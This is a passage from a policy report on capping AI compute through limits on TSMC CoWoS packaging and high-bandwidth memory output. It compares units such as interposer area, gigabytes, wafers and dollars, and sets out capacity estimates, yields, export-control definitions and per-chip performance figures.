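| 3.3 reticles, about the size of a B200's | 2,830 mm² | 12 | 16 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,700 mm² | 5 | 9 |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,150 mm² | 1 | 5 |

For the 5.5-reticle size, TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) cites a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that a wafer now holds seven packages, or in some cases only four. Both counts are below the nine squares that would fit, perhaps because the interposers are oblong or need wide margins. The newspaper gives Rubin as an example of this size, but that is uncertain because Vardaman expected 5.5 reticles only for a later version, Rubin Ultra. A regulator should therefore take the number from the actual wafer layout, not a formula.

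A fixed cap on wafers can also become stricter when interposers get larger, because more of each wafer's edge goes to waste. Twenty-nine interposers of 1,700 mm² cover 70 percent of a wafer, while seven of 4,700 mm² cover only 47 percent. After a switch from the smaller size to the larger, the cap would therefore allow a third less interposer area, even though no one had decided to tighten it. This would give designers a reason to go back to smaller packages. A cap on interposer area avoids both effects.

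Even a perfect wafer count says little about the number of accelerators unless inspectors know the mix of designs. UBS expected Nvidia to want 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, as Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*, reports. Before losses, that is 4.7 million packages at seven per wafer and 10.8 million at 16. The real number depends on how many of the wafers are for Rubin and how many for Blackwell. (How much computing power each package provides is a separate question.)

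### The three kinds of CoWoS

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in their interposers. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon. CoWoS-R uses an organic material, which is cheaper but cannot carry wiring as fine. CoWoS-L also uses an organic interposer, with small silicon bridges embedded where the dies need the densest connections.

SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia moved from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L with Blackwell because large pieces of silicon are hard to handle, which lowers yields. TSMC began producing its first 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L in 2024 and was already developing a 5.5-reticle version, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. DIGITIMES expected CoWoS-L to make up 75 percent of the total by the last quarter of 2026.

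Yields for CoWoS-S are at least 95 percent, but Epoch AI assumes 65 to 95 percent for CoWoS-L, the process used in the B200. At 16 B200s per wafer, a million could have needed anywhere from 66,000 to 96,000 wafers. Epoch AI gives no separate range for CoWoS-R. Outsiders also disagree about which process some accelerators use. Epoch AI treats Amazon's Trainium chips as CoWoS-S, while Vardaman lists Trainium2 under CoWoS-R.

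Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that CoWoS yields had passed 98 percent by May 2026. If that figure applies to CoWoS-L as well, yield is no longer a large source of error, and a plant that reported losing a fifth of its packages would need to explain why. But a cap on wafers started would have loosened as yields rose, because an increase from 80 to 98 percent gives 22 percent more working packages from the same number of wafers.

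The law should cover all three versions of CoWoS under one definition because TSMC can convert lines from one to another. Nvidia has said that its CoWoS-S capacity would move to CoWoS-L, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. The law could define the process as joining processor dies to HBM on a shared layer of fine wiring, which would also cover similar processes at other companies.

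### Square panels

TSMC is developing a process called CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a square panel measuring 310 by 310 mm. Large interposers waste less space on a square panel than on a round wafer. The panel has 36 percent more area than a wafer but holds 78 percent more square interposers of 4,700 mm² (16 instead of nine).

A cap written in wafers would fail after this change. If the law covered only round 300 mm wafers, panels would not count. If it treated each panel as one wafer, TSMC could make 78 percent more packages of this size under the same cap. A fixed exchange rate between panels and wafers would also fail, because the right rate depends on the interposer's size.

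Panels also lack a standard size. ASE, an outside packaging company, already runs a line with 300 by 300 mm panels, according to TrendForce. Taiwanese display makers package simpler chips on panels as large as 620 by 750 mm, more than six times the area of a wafer. TrendForce expects these companies to have an advantage as the industry moves to glass (*TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development*, 2026). Interposer area works as a unit for any of these shapes.

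Published schedules for CoPoS disagree. TrendForce expects trial production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the company had built a pilot line and that output would rise meaningfully in two to three years, according to TrendForce's *Glass Substrates Eye 2027 Launch, Scale Toward 2030 as CoWoS Costs Rise* (2026). A Korean newspaper reported that TSMC could mass-produce panel packages as early as 2027, but people in Taiwan's industry thought that was too early, according to TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026).

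There are good reasons to expect a later date. Shilov thinks the first products are more likely to arrive in 2029 or 2030. DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) cites technical problems with the tiny metal-filled holes that carry signals through a glass interposer. Ibiden, a large Japanese maker of chip substrates, does not expect the industry to solve these problems before 2030. Wei knows the most about TSMC's progress, but company heads tend to be optimistic about their own schedules.

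Wafers will stay in use after panels arrive. According to Shilov, senior TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said that panels may complement CoWoS but would not replace it for the largest processors, and TSMC plans CoWoS interposers of up to 14 reticles. Only two or three interposers of that size would fit on a wafer. A treaty that takes effect in the late 2020s could easily have to cover both wafers and panels, so writing the limit as an area from the start would be simpler.

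### TSMC's packaging plants

TSMC numbers its packaging plants with the letters AP, for advanced packaging. Only some of them are important for CoWoS. The following table draws mainly on TrendForce's summaries of Taiwanese news reports:

| Plant | Location | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| AP1 | Hsinchu | Packaging for 2 nm chips |
| AP3 | Longtan | Apple's processors |
| AP5 | Taichung | Packaging for 2 nm chips |
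| AP6 | Zhunan | CoWoS, SoIC, phone-chip packaging and testing |
| AP7 | Chiayi | SoIC, with CoPoS to follow |
| AP8 | Tainan | CoWoS |
| VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary | Taiwan | Trial equipment for CoPoS |
| First US plant | Arizona | Volume production from 2028 |
| Second US plant | Arizona | SoIC and CoPoS from 2029 or 2030 |

AP8 is a former display factory that TSMC bought from Innolux. TrendForce expected it to start small-scale production by the end of 2025 (*TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan*, 2024), and Borecraft expects it to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That would be almost a third of TSMC's total on the most recent estimates. None of these reports breaks down the other 90,000 or so wafers a month by plant.

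The list of packaging plants to inspect will keep changing. TSMC plans to convert some of its older 200 mm wafer factories in Taiwan into packaging plants, and suppliers delivered the first CoPoS trial machines to VisEra in the first half of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Global suppliers race accelerates*). An agreement therefore needs a rule for adding plants to the list. Machine deliveries would be a good trigger because they come months before production.

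### How little outsiders know about capacity

TSMC gives only a growth rate for its packaging capacity. According to TrendForce, it has said CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80 percent, capacity would increase about 19-fold in five years, but nobody can convert that into a number of wafers without a starting figure.

Analysts fill the gap with information from equipment makers and investors. In July 2026, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese repost of DIGITIMES' reporting, said that TSMC had planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but would pass 130,000. It described TSMC's target of about 200,000 for 2027 as probably low, with optimists expecting 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gave 130,000 for the end of 2026, but put 260,000 in 2028.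 The estimates for the end of 2026 have varied widely:

| Published | Source | Wafers a month at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TechSpot | 140,000–150,000 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 |
| July 2026 | Eastmoney | More than 130,000 |
| September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 |

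If 130,000 is right, DIGITIMES' June 2025 forecast was a third too low, while TechSpot's much older one was only slightly too high. Some of the disagreement comes from forecasting rather than measurement. DIGITIMES expected weaker orders from Nvidia, but TSMC sped up its expansion instead. Estimates for past dates are closer together. Epoch AI uses 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025, and Eastmoney gives 70,000.

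That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures may share the same few sources. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 matches an earlier forecast in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. Epoch AI also cites TrendForce for that year, but nobody outside TSMC and its suppliers seems to have done an actual count.

Revenue does not help much in estimating output either. Advanced packaging made up about 8 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, but that includes packaging for phone chips, and estimates of the price of a CoWoS wafer vary. The Commercial Times puts the average at about $10,000, while Epoch AI assumes $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L. A billion dollars of revenue could therefore mean anywhere from about 59,000 to 100,000 wafers.

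These errors would matter as soon as governments tried to set a cap. Suppose they agreed to hold packaging at its end-of-2026 level and set the limit at 120,000 wafers a month. If the true figure were 140,000, TSMC would have to cut capacity by 14 percent. If they set the limit at 140,000 and the true figure were 120,000, TSMC could expand by 17 percent. So the agreement would have to begin with TSMC declaring its capacity, which inspectors could check against the machines in each plant.

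### What counting inside the plants would add

Inspectors in the plants could replace most of Epoch AI's assumptions with records. They would see how many wafers each line started in a given month, which version of CoWoS each wafer used, how many interposers it held and how many packages failed.

Inspecting packaging lines would help most by explaining the about 84,000 wafers of capacity that the four big designers did not use in 2025. Some of that capacity may not exist, because the figure also includes any error in Epoch AI's model. For the first quarter of 2025, a meaningful share of Epoch AI's simulations had the four designers using more packaging than TSMC could provide, which is impossible. An inspector with a month of line records could determine how many wafers went through the line and for whom.

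TSMC would not welcome counts by product, because they would show how many accelerators each of its customers was about to sell. The company guards its plans closely. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* that its CoPoS suppliers are under a gag order. Inspectors could keep the product counts confidential and publish only the total interposer area, which is another advantage of writing the cap in that unit.

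A count at TSMC alone would be incomplete, because outside packaging companies were expected to add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. But inspectors could first test the method at a single site, AP8, which would cover almost a third of TSMC's CoWoS capacity if it has grown as expected.

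## Counting high-bandwidth memory output

A cap on HBM could limit the number of finished stacks, the gigabytes in them, their bandwidth, the DRAM wafers that go into them, or the money that buyers pay. Gigabytes of finished, tested memory are probably the best unit. The largest stack in the current generation, HBM4, holds four times as much as an HBM2E stack from around 2020, so a cap on the number of stacks would allow more memory as the technology improved. The problem with counting DRAM wafers is that the same production lines also make ordinary memory for phones and servers.

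### From DRAM wafer to stack

The fab makes DRAM wafers much as it would for ordinary memory, but it also etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias, or TSVs, carry signals and power up and down the finished stack. The maker then grinds the back of each wafer until the copper shows through and only a thin sheet of silicon remains.

The dies have to be thin because the stack must be about as tall as the processor beside it. The previous generation was 720 micrometres tall, and TechPowerUp reported that the industry had settled on 775 for HBM4, about the thickness of a single wafer before grinding. A stack of 16 dies on a base die has 17 layers, which leaves about 46 micrometres for each layer and its joint.

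The base die connects the stack to the processor. It contains the processor interface, a central area of vias leading to the dies above, and test circuits, according to *DL-PIM* (2025). Memory makers used to build it with a DRAM process, but HBM4 uses a logic process, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains. TrendForce reported that TSMC would make the base dies for SK hynix's HBM4. Each stack needs exactly one base die, so inspectors could use TSMC's deliveries as an independent upper limit on SK hynix's HBM4 output.

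HBM3E stacks have 8 or 12 DRAM dies, and the HBM4 standard allows 4 to 16. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) describes two ways to join the dies. One method uses micro-bumps, which are tiny contacts 55 micrometres apart, with a filler between the dies. The other, hybrid bonding, joins the copper on one die directly to the copper on the next, which saves height but is expensive.

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer goes on correctly 98 percent of the time, 85 percent of 8-high stacks will work, but only 78 percent of 12-high stacks and 72 percent of 16-high ones. Makers therefore test the dies before stacking and the stack afterwards. Micron markets its HBM2E as a "known good stacked die", and its HBM4 has circuits for testing itself, according to Mouser's *Micron HBM4 DRAM*.

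The final test is the natural point at which to count stacks. By then each one is a working device about 11 mm square that nobody could mistake for ordinary memory, and the maker already records the test result.

### Stacks, gigabytes, bandwidth, wafers or dollars

| Unit | What an inspector has to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finished stacks | Every stack that passes its final test | An HBM4 stack can hold anything from 12 to 64 GB |
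| Gigabytes | The same, plus each stack's capacity | Misses faster connections |
| Bandwidth | The same, plus each stack's rated speed | Buyers may run a stack faster than its rating |
| DRAM wafers | Every wafer on the line and its product | Most of the wafers are for ordinary memory |
| Dollars | Sales contracts | Prices can double in a year |

The next table shows how much stacks can differ. The HBM2E and HBM3E figures come from Micron, and the HBM4 figures come from All About Circuits' summary of the standard.

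| Stack | Capacity | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 16 GB | 410 GB/s | 26 GB/s |
| HBM3E, 12-high | 36 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 33 GB/s |
| HBM4, 8-high | 24 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 83 GB/s |
| HBM4, 12-high | 36 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| HBM4, 16-high, largest dies | 64 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 31 GB/s |

A cap of 100 million stacks a year would allow 1.6 billion GB of HBM2E or 6.4 billion GB of the largest HBM4. Switching from the first to the second would also raise total bandwidth nearly fivefold without changing the official count. A stack cap would therefore encourage makers to build the tallest stacks they could.

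The average memory per stack can also fall. Samsung and SK hynix planned to ship Nvidia more 8-high HBM4 and less 12-high in the second half of 2026, partly because shorter stacks are easier to cool, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026). An 8-high stack has a third less memory than a 12-high one, a difference that a count of stacks would not show.

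Counting gigabytes fixes this, because a stack's capacity is the number of dies times the capacity of each. But a stack's height does not affect its bandwidth, since an 8-high HBM4 stack has the same 2,048-bit interface as a 16-high one. Under a cap of 36 million GB, a company could make a million 12-high stacks or 1.5 million 8-high stacks, and the shorter ones would provide 50 percent more total bandwidth.

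That matters because bandwidth often limits how fast an accelerator can run a model. *Upright DRAM on Logic* explains that a language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt together, and computing speed limits this phase. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and bandwidth limits this phase because the model has to read all its weights from memory at each step. A gigabyte cap would therefore push designers towards short, fast stacks, which are also cheaper to make. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) chose 8-high HBM4 for its proposed accelerator partly to reduce manufacturing cost and power use.

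A bandwidth cap would have the opposite effect, since extra layers would be free. It would also be easier to cheat. A stack's bandwidth is:

bandwidth in GB/s = width of the interface in bits × speed of each connection in Gb/s ÷ 8

For HBM4 this gives 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s. The width is a physical feature, but the speed is a rating, and ratings differ even within a generation. Micron's figure of 410 GB/s for HBM2E assumes 3.2 Gb/s per connection, while AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* gives 3.6 Gb/s and 461 GB/s for the same generation. For HBM4E, an improved version expected by 2027, designers plan to keep the width and raise the speed to 12 Gb/s, which would give about 3,000 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*. Under a bandwidth cap, a maker could rate its stacks below the speed they can reach, and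 the buyer could then run them faster.

Capacity is harder to understate because the dies are physically in the stack. An inspector at the factory could watch the test machine write to the whole memory and read it back. Checking a stack that is already inside an accelerator takes much more work. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* analysed a 12-high stack from a B300 by using X-rays and electron microscopes, cutting through the stack and removing its layers.

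Gigabytes therefore seem the better basis for a legal limit, but a regulator would have to correct for bandwidth. At the same height and die size, an HBM4 stack provides about two-thirds more bandwidth per gigabyte than an HBM3E stack. The law could count a gigabyte of each new generation at a higher rate, and the regulator could set that rate before production begins.

Dollars are the worst unit for a law, though Epoch AI and other outside analysts often have no better unit available. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70 in 2027. A cap of $35 billion, about the size of the 2025 market, would allow 2.6 billion GB at the lower price but only 1.2 billion GB at the higher one. In early 2026 the same cap would have allowed more memory over time, because HBM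 contract prices were falling, according to TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn*.

### The US definition of HBM

A cap also has to define which memory counts, and a treaty could borrow the definition in US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added category 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth of the package or stack divided by its area. DRAM above the threshold counts as HBM even if it does not follow the industry standard.

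Micron gives the dimensions of its HBM3E stack as 11 by 11 mm, or 121 mm². The natural comparison is GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards, which comes in packages of 12 by 14 mm, or 168 mm², according to Micron. Faster versions exist. Tom's Hardware's *Micron joins the 3GB GDDR7 party, introduces 36 Gbps modules for GPUs* reports that Samsung's runs at up to 42.5 Gb/s and that SK Hynix is working on 48 Gb/s. The table assumes that these use the same size of package:

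| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | GB/s per mm² | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 1,200 GB/s | 121 mm² | 9.9 | Yes |
| GDDR7 at 32 Gb/s | 128 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.76 | No |
| GDDR7 at 42.5 Gb/s | 170 GB/s | 168 mm² | 1.01 | No |
| GDDR7 at 48 Gb/s | 192 GB/s | 168 mm² | 1.14 | No |

HBM3E is at almost five times the threshold. GDDR7 would have to reach 84 Gb/s in the same package to cross it, so the threshold should still separate the two for some years.

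The result depends on measuring the area from above. A 12-high stack contains 13 dies including the base, with a combined area of up to about 1,570 mm². Dividing the bandwidth by that total would give 0.76 GB/s per mm², the same as GDDR7. The rule cannot mean the combined area, because the bureau states that all HBM stacks in production exceed the threshold. The bureau's separate definition of memory density refers explicitly to the "footprint" of the package or stack, and a treaty should use that word.

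For a production cap, 2 is a more useful threshold than 3.3, the figure that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives. A threshold of 3.3 would exempt only HBM2, introduced in 2016. That figure is the upper limit for a licence exception, which lets some less dense memory go to packaging sites in China on conditions that include matching the number of stacks sent out and returned.

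The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. This works equally well for a cap, but two other parts of the definition would cause problems.

If a stack is inside a package, the rule uses the package's area. An HBM3E stack alone in a 25 by 25 mm package would have a density of 1.9 and fall outside the definition. A cap could avoid this by always measuring the bare stack. This would also help with SPHBM4, a new version of HBM4 for ordinary packages that do not need an interposer. The standards body JEDEC approved it in 2026, according to Wccftech's *JEDEC Approves SPHBM4 to Break HBM's Costly Packaging Bottleneck*.

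The rule also excludes HBM that shares a package with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing. That makes sense for exports, because other categories already cover accelerators. In a production cap, it could exempt memory from the count because it was packaged with a processor. The boundary between memory and processor is also becoming less clear, since a base die made on a logic process can do some computing. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* describes an accelerator made of 16 logic chiplets, each carrying its own HBM4 stack, with 384 GB in total. It would be simpler to count all the DRAM in such stacks, whatever the base die does.

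### How much each company makes

Public figures for HBM capacity are usually in DRAM wafers per month. The table below combines a March 2024 forecast in Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* with industry estimates that TrendForce cited in September 2026. The revenue shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*.

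| Company | Wafers a month, forecast for 2024 | Wafers a month, 2026 estimate | Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 120,000–125,000 | 150,000–200,000 | 50% |
| Samsung | 130,000 | 150,000–200,000 | 33% |
| Micron | 20,000 | 40,000–50,000 in 2025, about 100,000 by the end of 2026 | 18% |

(None of this includes Chinese companies, which are trying to make HBM of their own.)

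SK Hynix and Samsung appear to have the same HBM wafer capacity, but SK Hynix earns about 50 percent more from HBM. If each had capacity for 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and Micron had capacity for 50,000, Samsung would have had 44 percent of the capacity and 33 percent of the revenue, and Micron about 12 percent of the capacity and 18 percent of the revenue.

Yield explains part of the gap. Samsung's HBM4 yield reportedly rose from about 60 percent to nearly 80 percent in six months. It was using about 75,000 wafers a month for HBM4, half its HBM total. If each wafer holds 450 dies and each stack needs 12 of them, that is about 1.7 million working stacks a month at the lower yield and 2.25 million at the higher one. The difference is enough for 70,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, from the same number of wafers. (The 450 is a guess. About 520 dies of 121 mm² would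 fit on a wafer, and HBM4 dies are larger.)

Capacity is also a poor guide to sales. Accelerator designers test each maker's memory before buying it, and TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) named this certification, along with yield, as a limit on supply. When Nvidia raised its requirements for HBM4, the makers had to submit new samples. A company can therefore have the machines and the wafers but no approved product to ship. Sales revenue also depends on prices, which differ between makers because each negotiates its own contracts and sells its own mix of generations.

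The wafer figures measure different things. TrendForce's 150,000 for SK Hynix in October 2025 was TSV capacity, the number of wafers in which the company could make vertical connections. The 150,000 it cited for Samsung a year later was the number of wafers the company was actually processing. Total DRAM revenue is an even worse guide to HBM. Samsung's was $61.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix's $38.6 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), although SK Hynix sold more HBM.

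A treaty that divided a cap among the three companies would have to choose one of these measures, and the choice would shift a lot of money among them. Samsung would get about as much as SK Hynix if the cap were divided by wafers, but a third less if it were divided by revenue. Declared gigabytes from final test records would at least give the companies a common starting point.

### The mixing problem in DRAM fabs

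A cap on DRAM wafers would have much the same weakness as a cap on logic wafers. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of the three companies' wafers and of the DRAM bits they supply. The last two columns follow from those estimates:

| End of year | Share of wafers | Share of bits | Wafers per bit, compared with ordinary DRAM | Extra HBM from 1% false labels |
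|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times | 4.6% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times | 3.5% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times | 2.3% |

False labels would add less to AI output here than on logic wafers, where mislabeling 1 percent of wafers in 2025 would have added 9 percent. But they would add at least 20 times as much as at the finished HBM stage, where mislabeling 1 percent would have added 0.11 percent.

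HBM needs more wafers per bit than ordinary DRAM because its dies are larger and more of them fail. In 2024, HBM took up 60 percent more wafer area and had yields of 50 to 60 percent, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer*. If 90 percent of ordinary dies work, HBM needs about 2.6 times as many wafers per bit. This ratio changes as yields improve and dies grow, so a fixed cap on wafers would allow a different amount of memory each year. Sean now puts the ratio at three to four.

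Regulators could count only wafers from the newest DRAM lines, where HBM's share is higher. TrendForce expected HBM to account for 35 percent of advanced-process wafers by the end of 2024. Even then, most of the wafers would be for other products, and if 1 percent of the wafers labeled for those products were actually for HBM, they would add 1.9 percent to HBM output.

### Steps that only HBM needs

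Falsely labelled wafers are useless until somebody turns them into stacks, and that requires steps that ordinary memory mostly skips:

| Step | Shared with ordinary memory? | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Making the memory cells | Yes, on the same lines | Wafers, by product |
| Making vertical connections | Partly, since some large server modules use them | Wafers etched |
| Stacking on a base die | No | Base dies received and stacks begun |
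| Final test of the stack | No | Stacks passed, with their gigabytes |

The machines that make vertical connections are distinctive enough for export law to cover them specifically. A 2024 US rule covers etching tools that cut more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, keep the variation in depth across a wafer to no more than 2 percent, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. A cap could require makers to register the same tools. The register would show how many wafers a plant could prepare for stacking, but not how many it actually prepared.

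Memory makers can switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM fairly easily, because the cells for both are made on the same lines and ordinary DRAM doesn't need HBM's later steps. Ordinary server memory has earned more per wafer than HBM since the first quarter of 2026, so TrendForce expects memory makers to divide their wafers between the two according to the HBM prices they can negotiate.

Switching from ordinary memory to HBM takes longer than switching back. A company needs machines to etch, stack and test, and the skill to run them at a good yield. In 2024, Micron's expected capacity was only about half of what the industry had predicted, mainly because it lacked experience with TSVs. Two years later, it was on course to double its capacity within a year. SK Hynix has more experience and can move faster. In mid-November 2026, it was discussing orders for machines to bond, cut and test HBM4, and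 it planned to have them in full operation in the first half of 2027, less than eight months later (권, 2026, *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*). Building a new DRAM fab takes several years, but a company that already has fabs can make more HBM by giving up some ordinary memory.

Inspectors would therefore have some months' warning of a new stacking line if equipment suppliers had to report their orders. They would have much less warning if a company restarted stacking machines that the cap had left idle, because the company would only have to supply those machines with wafers meant for ordinary DRAM. As with idle packaging lines, inspectors would have to seal the machines or keep a continuous record of their use.

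## Turning a count into computing power and setting the cap

A cap on memory, packaging or wafers limits computing power only through a conversion rate:

permitted computing power = capped units × operations per second per unit

For example, 80 million GB of HBM is enough for a million H100s or about 278,000 Rubins, and the Rubins would do about 12 percent more calculations per second. With other designs, the same memory could support anywhere from an eighth to more than twice the H100s' computing power.

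### Speed per stack and per gigabyte

Manufacturers quote several speeds for each chip, because a chip works faster on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers than on more precise 16-bit ones. Nvidia also quotes "sparse" speeds, which assume the chip can skip half the calculations. The table uses non-sparse 16-bit speeds, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second).

| Accelerator | Speed | Stacks | GB | TB/s | Speed per stack | Speed per GB | Speed per TB/s |
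|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 5 | 80 | 3.35 | 198 | 12.4 | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 6 | 141 | 4.8 | 165 | 7.0 | 206 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 6 | 96 | 4.0 | 25 | 1.5 | 37 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 192 | 7.7 | 281 | 11.7 | 292 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 8 | 288 | 7.7 | 281 | 7.8 | 292 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 8 | 288 | 22 | 500 | 13.9 | 182 |
| Google Trillium | 918 | 2 | 32 | 1.6 | 459 | 28.7 | 560 |
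| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 8 | 192 | 7.4 | 288 | 12.0 | 313 |
| AMD MI300X (an older model) | 1,307 | 8 | 192 | 5.3 | 163 | 6.8 | 247 |

Most of the speeds come from Nvidia and from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The H20's figures are from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the MI300X's are from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*. The stack counts for the H20 and Trillium are inferred from their memory and bandwidth.

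Even with official figures, a regulator has to make choices. Nvidia lists Rubin's bandwidth as 22 TB/s in one system and 19.2 TB/s in another. It lists 2.1 TB of memory for a board of eight B300s, slightly less than eight times 288 GB. A cap should count what the stacks physically hold, so the table uses 288 GB per B300. There is also a faster version of the B300 that reaches 2,500 TFLOP/s, according to Lockwood.

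The H100 is eight times as fast per gigabyte of HBM as the H20, whose processor Nvidia slowed to meet US export limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H20 a degraded H200. If it uses the same die as the H200 and H100, a logic wafer's worth of H100s is also 6.7 times as fast as a logic wafer's worth of H20s. Counting parts at any stage would miss a change like this, so the problem is not specific to HBM.

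The H100 and H200 are a fairer test. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) explains that they contain the same logic die. The H200 has an extra memory stack and a newer type of memory, which give it 76 percent more memory. Its processing speed is the same, so its speed per gigabyte is much lower. The B300 likewise has 50 percent more memory than the B200 and the same 16-bit speed. Google's chips vary even more. Trillium has more than twice the speed per gigabyte of its successor, Ironwood, and six times that of the earlier TPU v5p.

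### The same test for packaging and logic wafers

The next table covers only Nvidia's chips, because the sizes of Google's and AMD's interposers are harder to estimate. Its figures exclude production losses and use about 63 dies per logic wafer for the H100, 64 for the B200 and 59 for Rubin, which has two dies of the largest printable size. Rubin appears twice because its interposer could be 3.3 or 5.5 reticles. One PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s.

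| Accelerator | TFLOP/s per package | TFLOP/s per cm² of interposer | PFLOP/s per CoWoS wafer | PFLOP/s per logic wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 58 | 29 | 62 |
| H20 | 148 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| B200 and B300 | 2,250 | 80 | 36 | 72 |
| Rubin, smaller interposer | 4,000 | 141 | 64 | 118 |
| Rubin, larger interposer | 4,000 | 85 | 28 | 118 |

Between the H100 and Rubin, speed per package quadrupled, speed per stack grew 2.5-fold and speed per logic wafer nearly doubled. Speed per area of interposer grew 1.5- to 2.4-fold. Speed per gigabyte grew only 12 percent, because Nvidia added memory almost as fast as it added speed.

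Of the possible counting units, a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory has corresponded to the steadiest amount of computing power from one generation of Nvidia's flagship chips to the next, but to one of the least steady within a generation. A logic wafer yields the same computing power whether its dies go into H100s or H200s, but more with each new process. The difference matters because a designer can change the amount of memory beside a die far more easily than get more speed from the same silicon.

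Another weakness of logic wafers as a counting unit is that the number of working dies per wafer is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 40 to 70 percent of B200 dies work, most likely about 60 percent, so a wafer of them could provide 29 to 50 PFLOP/s. Finished HBM has already passed its tests, so the only later loss is in packaging.

### Choosing a number format

The choice of number format can matter more than the choice of counting unit. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but almost nine times as fast at 8-bit. Its speed per gigabyte of memory is therefore 12 percent higher than the H100's at 16-bit and 2.5 times as high at 8-bit.

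Khan and colleagues say that leading AI companies used 8-bit arithmetic more often than 4-bit in late 2025, and that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train one kind of large model with a quarter as many chips as the B200. That fourfold reduction is close to Rubin's 3.9-fold lead over the B200 in 8-bit speed, and far from its 1.8-fold lead in 16-bit speed. Nvidia chose the comparison, so it probably favours Rubin, but a regulator who used only 16-bit speeds would underestimate what Rubin can do.

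US export rules deal with this by using "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in each format by the number of bits and takes the highest result. The H100 scores about 15,800, the B200 36,000, the B300 54,000 and Rubin 140,000. A production cap could use the same measure, but the B300 scores 50 percent more than the B200 only because of faster 4-bit arithmetic, which may be of little use in training. The worked examples below use 16-bit speeds, so they probably understate how much Rubin would loosen a cap.

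### Training and text generation

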